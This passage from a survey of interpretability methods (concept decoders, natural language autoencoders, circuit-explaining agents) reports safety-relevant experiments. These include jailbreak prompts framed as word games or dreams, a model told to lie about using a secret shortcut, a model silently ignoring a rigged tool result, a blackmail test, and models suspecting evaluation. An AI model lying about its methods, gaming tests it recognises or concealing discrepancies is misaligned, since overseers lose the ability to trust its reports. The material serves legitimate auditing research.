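After the first stage, the decoder can continue text but has not been trained to answer questions about the model. The second stage uses SynthSys, a dataset introduced in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Each example has a system prompt that reveals a fact about the user, such as that she is a mother of two, and a user message whose answer depends on that fact, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding.

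The labels describe what the model assumed about the user, whereas LatentQA's describe only the instruction the model received. Choi and colleagues had the subject model answer each message twice, and GPT-4.1-mini judged what kind of user the model had assumed. They kept an example only if the attribute's most likely value matched the system prompt and was more likely than without the system prompt. The second condition matters because models make some assumptions by default, such as that a user lives in the United States. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this filtering left 78,964 examples covering 80 attributes.

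Some evidence suggests that this kind of training works as intended. Choi and colleagues trained a LatentQA decoder, which has no bottleneck, on SynthSys and tested it on real conversations. An explainer should report the model's assumptions rather than guess the truth, and the decoder's answers about gender agreed with the model's apparent assumption 73% of the time and with the user's actual gender 61% of the time.

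Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the PCD on 78 of the attributes and held out gender and age for testing. At this stage they froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, so the concepts kept their meanings. Half of the training data was still web text, to limit forgetting. The encoder received activations from the user message only, so information in the system prompt could reach the decoder only if the subject model carried it into those activations.

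### Better concepts, up to a point

The researchers evaluated the concepts using a simulation score, averaged over 400 random concepts, and a test of coverage. In the coverage test, for each user attribute, they found the single concept whose activation best separated one group of users from another, then measured its accuracy on new examples.

Both measures improved with more training data when training included the auxiliary loss. Without it, the simulation score levelled off and coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens. Even with it, gains were small beyond about 100 million tokens.

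Standard SAEs trained on the same text did not level off in this way. With fewer than 36 million tokens, the PCD's concepts had higher simulation scores than those of SAEs with 16 or 50 active concepts. With more data, the SAEs with 50 active concepts overtook the PCD. These SAEs have a wider channel, since choosing 50 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 536 bits, but widening the PCD's channel brought little or no improvement.

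Unlike PCDs, SAEs have no language model as a decoder, reproduce activations instead of predicting tokens, and work on the current token instead of later ones. To find out which difference mattered, Huang and colleagues trained hybrid SAEs to leave the subject model's output probabilities unchanged when the rebuilt activation replaced the original. One version compared the probabilities at the same tokens and another at later tokens. Both levelled off like the PCD, and their coverage got worse with more data.

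This suggests that the plateau comes from training on outputs. The researchers think this goal may be too easy and so provide a weaker training signal than reproducing all 4,096 numbers. If so, that is a problem for Transluce's broader argument, which relies on behaviour prediction continuing to improve explainers as data grows. One hundred million tokens is also very little by the standards of language model training. The plateau may only be a limit of this objective and this simple encoder, but no one has yet shown that a PCD can get past it.

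For the remaining experiments, the researchers chose the PCD trained on 72 million tokens, which had the best concepts before the plateau. They generated a written description for each of its 32,768 concepts.

### Questions about new attributes

The first test of the whole system used multiple-choice questions about gender and age, the two attributes left out of fine-tuning. The main baseline was a LatentQA decoder, which received the activations directly. The PCD did much worse than LatentQA when it had little pretraining, but the two did about equally well once the PCD had been pretrained on 36 million tokens or more. Passing everything through sixteen concepts per token therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this task.

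A PCD with a frozen SAE as its encoder did poorly, even though it had the same kind of decoder and the SAE's concepts had better simulation scores. Concepts that are easy to describe are evidently not always the most useful to a decoder.

The concepts sometimes require interpretation. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The relevant active concepts were described as "the token 'Jeff' when it is part of names or geographical references" and "the name 'Luis' in various contexts", though neither name had come up. Male names could plausibly lead the decoder to the right answer, but someone reading the concepts without knowing the question might well think the conversation was about a man called Jeff.

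### Things the model does not report

Three case studies concern information that the subject model has but usually doesn't report. Huang and colleagues compared the PCD with asking the model directly and with a LatentQA decoder trained in the same two stages, but not with a hand-built interpretability agent. They also tested the PCD with 32 or 64 active concepts, and with the encoder removed so that the decoder received raw activations. The decoder had never trained on such inputs, so one would expect it to perform worse.

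A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers applied three known kinds to 50 harmful requests. One splits the request up within a word game, one hides it among harmless tasks, and one presents it as part of a dream in a story. The researchers gave the decoder activations from the prompt but not from the response, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. GPT-5-mini counted an answer as showing awareness only if the answer explicitly named the harmful action.

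On the dream prompts, the PCD succeeded 50% of the time, and no other method reached 30%. It also did better on average than LatentQA and direct questions, though results varied a lot between the three kinds of jailbreak. On the word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the success rate. With the bottleneck, the PCD began to succeed on the word game only at around 72 million tokens of pretraining. Using 32 concepts instead of 16 helped, but using 64 could make results worse. The absolute rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried three wordings of the question and reported the best one for each method and each kind of jailbreak.

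The word "awareness" is also too strong for what this test measures. The harmful request is in the prompt, so a decoder can score perfectly by recovering the words and repeating the most alarming ones. The researchers kept only prompts that had successfully jailbroken the model, so the results can't show whether the decoder would distinguish a jailbreak that is about to work from one that the model will refuse, which is what someone monitoring a model would most like to know.

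**Secret hints.** In the second study, the model was asked for one of 50 prime numbers, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, which it could not work out unaided. The prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and instructed the model to pretend that it had worked the number out. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model usually made up a clever method. The decoder received activations from the user's message and answered a similar question. The PCD without its bottleneck revealed the hint most often, LatentQA slightly less often, and asking the model far less often. With 16 concepts, the PCD almost never revealed the hint until it had trained on 72 million tokens.

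The decoder could also pass this test by text inversion. One typical PCD answer was that the assistant was "using a top-secret shortcut", a phrase that appears in the prompt. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the decoder claims there was a shortcut when the prompt contained none, or when the model had a hint but did not need it. The model's failure to confess is also a weak baseline, because the model was following instructions when it lied. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that good answers from explainers like LatentQA and PCDs are not enough to show that they have analysed the activations faithfully.

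**Injected concepts.** This objection applies less to the third study. It follows an Anthropic experiment in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 noticed the concept about 20% of the time. For each of the same 58 concepts, Huang and colleagues had a language model write two short passages, similar in form, only one of which hinted at the concept. They took the difference between Llama's activations on the two passages as the direction for the concept, added it to the activations for the message "Hi.", and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts.

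The message contained no trace of the concept, so recovering the message's text would not help identify it. The PCD named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the subject model did, although it had never trained on altered activations. With more pretraining, the version with 16 concepts caught up with the version without a bottleneck. The PCD's wrong answers were often close, such as space and astronomy for "Satellites", but for "Dog" it described a virtual assistant. Each direction comes from the contrast between two passages, so it may reflect the passages' vocabulary more than anything the model would represent on its own.

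The PCD's readable concepts did less well in the same study. For each injected direction, the researchers took the 16 closest concepts and had GPT-5-mini judge their descriptions. Both the PCD's dictionary and the best SAE's reliably included at least one related concept, but the SAE's included more that were directly relevant. Huang and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying this model's activations. Someone who needs only a list of readable concepts, not the decoder, would probably do better with an SAE.

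The case studies give another reason to think that the bottleneck helps in training, even where it hurts performance in use. A PCD with its encoder removed has the same architecture as LatentQA and was trained on the same data, yet it did better on jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that being limited to separate concepts during training made the decoder more sensitive to finer details.

### Can a reader audit the decoder?

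The main argument for the bottleneck is that it lets people check surprising answers. Huang and colleagues try this in two cases, which their announcement calls preliminary.

The first concerns refusals. Llama consistently refused 50 plainly harmful requests and usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it answered about half the time that the assistant was worried about legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the most active concepts included one whose description lists tokens such as full stops, followed by legal or formal settings, responsibility and mentions of the future. The researchers take this as independent evidence that Llama's activations represent legal concerns.

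The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same concept is active on other prompts, which the paper does not report. Being active on 96% of harmful requests would be strong evidence if the concept were active on only 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 19 to 1, but almost no evidence if it were active on 95% of them. The rate on harmless requests could well be high, because the concept's description begins with full stops and the sample request quoted in the paper ends in one. Testing fifty harmless requests with the same wording and punctuation would have shown whether it is.

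Even if the concept were rarely active on harmless requests, that would not show why the model refused. The refused requests are for help with crimes, so a legal concept could just reflect their topic. A better comparison would be with questions about crime that the model answers, such as how courts sentence burglars. The concept also doesn't explain the decoder's answers, because it was active in nearly every case but the decoder mentioned liability only about half the time.

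The claim of independence is also too strong, because the decoder's answer and the list of concepts both come from the same encoder, and any error in it affects both. The decoder's wording could not have influenced the descriptions, though, since a separate procedure wrote them.

A long list of concepts is also likely to contain a match by chance. A message of ten tokens can have up to 160 active concepts. If one description in a hundred mentioned law or responsibility, and the concepts were drawn at random, at least one would turn up in 80% of messages. The finding about refusals is stronger evidence than a single match, because the same concept was active nearly every time. But a reader who checks a single surprising answer by looking for a concept that fits it can't rule out chance in this way.

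The second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering on such questions, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Again there is no base rate, and because "9.11" looks like a date, it could activate these concepts even if they don't cause the error. But earlier Transluce research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects Llama's mistakes on these comparisons. The causal evidence for the decoder's answer comes from that experiment, not from the list of concepts.

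A PCD would make similar experiments easy. Researchers could set the law-related concept's score to zero and ask the question again to see whether the decoder's answer about liability depends on that concept. They could also remove the corresponding direction from Llama's own activations and see whether Llama still refuses. This would test whether the explanation is true, because it would show whether the refusal depends on the concept. Huang and colleagues report neither experiment.

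## Natural language autoencoders

A separate procedure must describe the concepts in a predictive concept decoder before a person can read them. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed this step by making a written description the bottleneck. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards explanations that lead to a close reconstruction.

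### From an activation to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model. The researchers take the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, scale it to a fixed length, and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The verbalizer receives neither the original text nor a question about it.

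The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into AR(z), an estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared error,

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E stands for the average over activations from a large body of text and over the explanations sampled for them. The researchers report this error as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

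FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, so L, their average, is 0.14. The FVE is 1 − 0.14 / 0.5, or 0.72.

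An explanation can have a high FVE and still make false statements. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, found that the explanation was enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

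The bottleneck is also much wider than a predictive concept decoder's. At about 17 bits per token, the figure for Llama's vocabulary, 500 tokens could carry up to 8,500 bits, more than 40 times as many as a choice of sixteen concepts. Fluent English carries far less, but 500 tokens still leave plenty of room to quote the original text.

### Training without known answers

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model it was copied from was never given an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, for which they cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. They ask Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point and to list the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation,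 and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The summaries are guesses generated by another model, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. But training needs a starting point like this, because in early experiments without one, the text became garbled in some runs even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

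The main stage uses no summaries. In an ordinary autoencoder, the reconstruction error would pass back through the bottleneck and adjust both halves together. That doesn't work here because the bottleneck is a sequence of separate words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead update the two models separately on each batch:

1. **Verbalizer.** For each activation, the verbalizer writes a group of explanations. Each receives the reward −log ‖h − AR(z)‖, which is higher when the reconstruction is closer. A reinforcement learning step then makes the better explanations in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. A penalty for moving away from the warm-start model, β · D_KL(AV ‖ AV_init), helps to keep the text fluent.
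2. **Reconstructor.** The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the same explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.

For example, if four explanations of one activation lead to reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first explanation more likely and the last less likely. The reconstructor, which is used to score the explanations, does not change during this step.

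Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

The explanations also became more informative on five tests in which the researchers knew what the activation should contain, such as traits of the user that the conversation implied. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The comparison is imperfect because the subject models also differed, but it is a reason not to use FVE to rank NLAs for different models.

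### No questions, and no cues to guess from

LatentQA and activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits what their training data can cover. The main stage of NLA training needs only activations, and running the model on any text produces one per token.

An NLA also has the practical advantage of not needing a question. An auditor often has only a vague idea of why a model behaved strangely and may not know what to ask. Questions can also suggest an answer, as when someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, whereas an NLA's explanation that mentions Russian does so without that hint.

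The disadvantage is that the auditor can't direct the NLA to a topic. If an explanation doesn't mention something, the activation may not contain it, or it may not have helped the reconstruction enough to be included.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get both benefits by training verbalizers on LatentQA's questions. The resulting oracles did better than one trained on the questions alone, so learning to reconstruct activations seems to teach some general skill at reading them. However, more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. Training a model to reproduce the words before an activation, which takes much less compute, often prepared it about as well. Rephrasing a question also shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points.

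### Editing an explanation to steer the model

The reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, so researchers can change a few words of an explanation and see what difference this makes to the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet in which, according to the NLA, Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

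Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They then added this difference to the model's activation at the line break,

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the change is half as long as the activation itself. At this strength or above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

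This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer had described the plan correctly, because a push towards "mouse" might make the model write that word even if it had not yet chosen a rhyme. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

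In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation for the token at the end of the code so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and steered with the difference at that token alone. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering in a random direction did. The edit seems to have changed something the model uses to choose, because it did not mention odd numbers as the answer to give. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

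### Two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues in the prompt that the user's first language was not English. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

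The researchers searched the explanations for the names of languages in five conversations, where the model replied in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began writing it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

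This is a strong check because the faulty examples can be confirmed without relying on the NLA. It supports the explanation of where the behaviour came from more than any particular claim about what the model thought of the user. There was also no comparison with investigators working without an NLA, who might have suspected the training data anyway.

The other investigation concerned tool results that the model ignored. In one test, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's explanations, it had already worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the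 conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. When the model gave its answer, it attended to the tool's result, but more strongly to its own earlier one. The graph therefore supports the claim that the model calculated the answer in advance. It doesn't test the claim about deception, which is based on the timing of a few phrases in the explanations.

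### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model realises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Models sometimes mention that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, it declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

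Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's reports changed in situations where the suspicion should be stronger or weaker. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A language model judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation, and they flagged the transcript if at least one did. On 186 explanations that two of the researchers had graded by hand, the judge agreed with them 97% of the time.

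**Tests and real use.** The researchers compared seven alignment tests and nine capability tests with real use of Claude. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% in ordinary use of the Claude app.

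The researchers derived a steering direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six tests where they tried it, adding this direction to the model's activations raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share.

Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

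All three results fit the claim that NLAs detect unspoken suspicion, but each also has a simpler explanation. Benchmark questions have a recognizable style, so the verbalizer may be describing the type of text rather than a belief about the situation. For instance, one flagged explanation described the text as "a complex GPQA-style question", after a well-known science benchmark. Rewriting the prompt removes these clues from the text, so the same explanation could also apply there. Steering is harder to explain this way because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the explanations may simply describe the added direction.

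The percentages also depend on the flagging rule. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would have at least one of their 50 explanations wrongly flagged. The rule can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA explanations led to fewer flagged transcripts than the model's own words, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

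A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work this out only when asked, or might not answer honestly. They did not report how well this method would have done in the same three comparisons.

### Better inputs and the limits of longer training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs help with tasks closer to a real audit. Their subject model was Qwen3-8B, and their basic NLA read a single activation from layer 24. They built three kinds of test:

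- **Latent knowledge.** The NLA's explanations should reveal the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's author.
- **Influence of a hint.** The model answers 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it gets the last question wrong, a judge uses the explanation to decide whether the mark was the cause. The researchers know the answer because they also ran the question without the mark.
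- **Fabrication.** The model has to look something up with a broken tool and invents a result without admitting it. The explanation should indicate that the result is made up.

Across 32 wordings of the question on the latent knowledge tests, Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate when it read the explanations than when it read the original text. The explanations therefore brought out information that the model had but did not report well when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might learn more by giving it the document than by reading a weaker model's activations.

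Bazzani and Mossing also tried four changes to the method.

| Change | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers | The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers at the same token | Detects more secret words and injected concepts that are clearest in early layers |
| Earlier positions | A small attention layer condenses all earlier activations into one extra input | Better at identifying a book's period, little change elsewhere |
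| Factuality supervision | For the last 50 training steps, a judge rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones | More accurate claims, but less sensitivity to injected concepts |
| Averaged activations | The verbalizer also trains on averages over up to 256 tokens | Better at reading long stretches of text at once |

An NLA with the first three changes beat the basic version on most tests, but not on the influence of hints or the blogger's age.

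Factuality supervision worked well only as a short final stage. Using the judge throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the NLA's explanations vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, the basic NLA's explanation included both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. With constant supervision, the explanation included only a "likely university setting", which is harder to get wrong but less useful.

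An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it explains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging activations reduces the computation by letting one explanation cover a whole passage. This works for information present throughout the passage, such as the fact that the model is making something up, but a signal at a single token gets lost. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead selects which tokens to explain.

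The most important finding is that longer training made the NLAs better at some tasks and worse at others. During the first 100 of 500 training steps, scores improved on every test. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at reconstruction and, for most of training, at finding secret words and injected concepts. But they got worse at identifying a book's period and at describing how the model had solved a maths problem without writing out its reasoning. These trends are averages over twelve training runs, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run, though all twelve used the same small subject model.

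A likely reason is that phrases compete for space. Explanations here had at most 150 tokens, and the reward depended only on rebuilding the activation, so a phrase that slightly improves the reconstruction will tend to replace one more useful to an auditor. The program's score kept rising while some of the explanations became less useful, which is a problem for the argument that explainers will keep improving with more compute as long as a program can check their task.

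In another experiment, the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. The longest passage its explanations copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the basic version, and its FVE was about 0.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached 0.64, so a short quotation was enough to achieve most of that FVE. Copying did not noticeably lower the scores on the auditing tests.

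### Explaining the difference between two activations

Developers often want to know what further training has changed in a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an NLA could describe the difference between a model's activations before and after such training. They used the NLAs Anthropic had released for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

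An NLA trains only on ordinary activations, so it may not be able to interpret the difference between two of them. The researchers first tested this with word analogies. For example, they subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman" and checked whether the explanation mentioned "queen". Over about 30,000 combinations, explanations of activations taken at the word itself named the right answer 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The combined activation still produced the answer 77–82% of the time in analogies where the added word's activation alone never did, so the result wasn't just an association with the added word.

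They then took Taboo models, which keep a secret word, and subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo models' activations on the same neutral prompts. For most of the secret words, at least one explanation of the difference contained the word. The best positions were usually in the fixed text before the user's message, such as the system prompt. An auditor could therefore find the word without designing a special prompt and before the model had written anything. However, the verbalizers produced "book" and "song" for nearly every model, so a word in an explanation is good evidence only if it doesn't also appear for other models.

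NLAs did less well at identifying models trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. A judge graded each method's findings from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. Because of the warm start, NLA explanations tend to begin with the genre and format of a text, which the agent reading them often mistook for the main finding.

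These experiments also show when an NLA can be reused. After light further training of the subject model, the FVE usually changed little and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, but it fell by 0.24–0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B on prompts that asked for the secret. After much heavier training on code, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B no longer worked. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses small trained adapters to translate other models' activations into a form that the same Qwen NLA can process. The reconstructions had cosine similarities of 0.82–0.85, compared with 0.87 for Qwen's own activations.

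Training on differences can also help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training two NLAs on six of the secret words and some of the analogies, with an extra reward for naming the right word. On seven secret words not used in this training, the share of explanations that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The extra reward requires known answers, so NLAs trained this way differ less from question-answering decoders.

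## Do an agent's experiments improve on a single pass?

Interpretability agents are worth using only if their experiments lead to better explanations. They might not if the underlying model is strong, because it may reach the same explanation in one pass from a standard set of results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found little difference. Several of these researchers, including Tamar Rott Shaham, had built the vision agent MAIA, so they are unlikely to have set out to discredit agents.

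### An agent that explains circuits

Their agent explains the parts of a circuit, a set of attention heads and MLP layers that together carry out one task. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights for choosing which tokens to read and what to copy from them. The best-known circuit handles the task from Munigety's study, completing "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, some of its heads detect the repeated name, and others keep later heads from attending to it. Heads called name movers then copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

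The agent receives a list of the circuit's components and has to work out what each one does. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and has three main tools:

- **Attention patterns** show how much a head attends to each earlier token.
- **The logit lens** converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token, as if the model ended there. For a name mover, "Anna" should come out near the top.
- **Activation patching** is an interchange intervention on a single component, whose output on one prompt replaces its output on another.

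The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for 10 prompts. It proposes several hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them, often using new sentences, repeating this until it settles on a description. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per component over 4.5 rounds. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

The single-pass baseline used the same model but could not choose which experiments to run. It received results from all three tools on 10 prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and wrote its description from those results alone.

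Haklay and colleagues tested the agent and the baseline on six published circuit analyses, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-5 matched each description to one of the roles that human researchers had given for that circuit. Both systems came fairly close to the published analyses and did about equally well.

This test may be too coarse to reveal an advantage, because each circuit has only two to seven roles. One circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. All eight of its attention heads have one role and all four of its MLP layers have the other, so knowing a component's type is enough to identify its role. In another circuit, which keeps track of which object is in which box, 40 of the 64 heads have the same role, so a system that always gave that role would be right 62.5% of the time.

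### Problems with using published answers

Haklay and colleagues argue that agreement with published work is a poor test for other reasons too, including that the published label may be wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the team checked 150 excerpts of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is probably still well above chance, since a head can usually attend to many tokens. But an agent could lose marks for describing this head more accurately than the original researchers did.

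Matching final answers also doesn't measure how a system reached them. While studying one name mover, the agent replaced "gave" with "talked to" and "listened to", swapped the order of the names, added a third person and tried companies instead of people. It concluded that the head works for human names but not for companies. The judge only had to recognise that the description was of a name mover, so this extra finding didn't raise the score and wouldn't have lowered it if it had been false.

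The third problem is that the model may remember the published findings. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name circuit without giving it any results, it named every published head for at least five of the six roles, with only two wrong additions. Its analyses gave little sign of this, as they never mentioned recognising the task and seldom used the published terms. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published findings but still guessed a broadly similar algorithm. Such guesses are easy because researchers have analysed few circuits in detail, and similar roles recur in them.

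To find out whether the systems relied on the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results for the name circuit. They replaced each result with

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result.

The accuracy of both systems fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their scores. Accuracy hardly changed at lower values, but this doesn't show that Claude was relying on memory, because a careful reader could still find the pattern. For example, a head might give the right name a probability of 0.9 on each of ten prompts. With α at 0.7, the right name still gets 0.27 every time, while the shuffled 0.63 goes to a different word each time.

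A more direct control would withhold the results altogether. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate astrophysics papers, includes a control that removes the tools for running code but still requires an answer to every task. Models could supply less than 9% of the answers from memory. The same control on circuits would show how much of each system's score comes from recall and guessing.

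### Swapping similar components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the model writes. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

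d(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the swap shifts the model's next-token probabilities. It is zero if they stay the same.

In a good grouping, each head should be close to the others in its group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.33. The table gives average scores for five of the circuits.

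| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, but usually worse than the human researchers. The agent did better than the other system on the two name circuits and worse on the other three, but the difference was larger than the variation between runs only on the last circuit. So this test, which does not depend on human labels, also shows no clear benefit from letting the model choose its experiments.

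Haklay and colleagues offer the test only as a proof of concept. Its score measures only the grouping, so exchanging the descriptions of two groups would leave it unchanged. Two heads that barely affect the output will also appear similar regardless of their functions, because swapping them changes little. Still, on four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones.

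### Circuits with known answers

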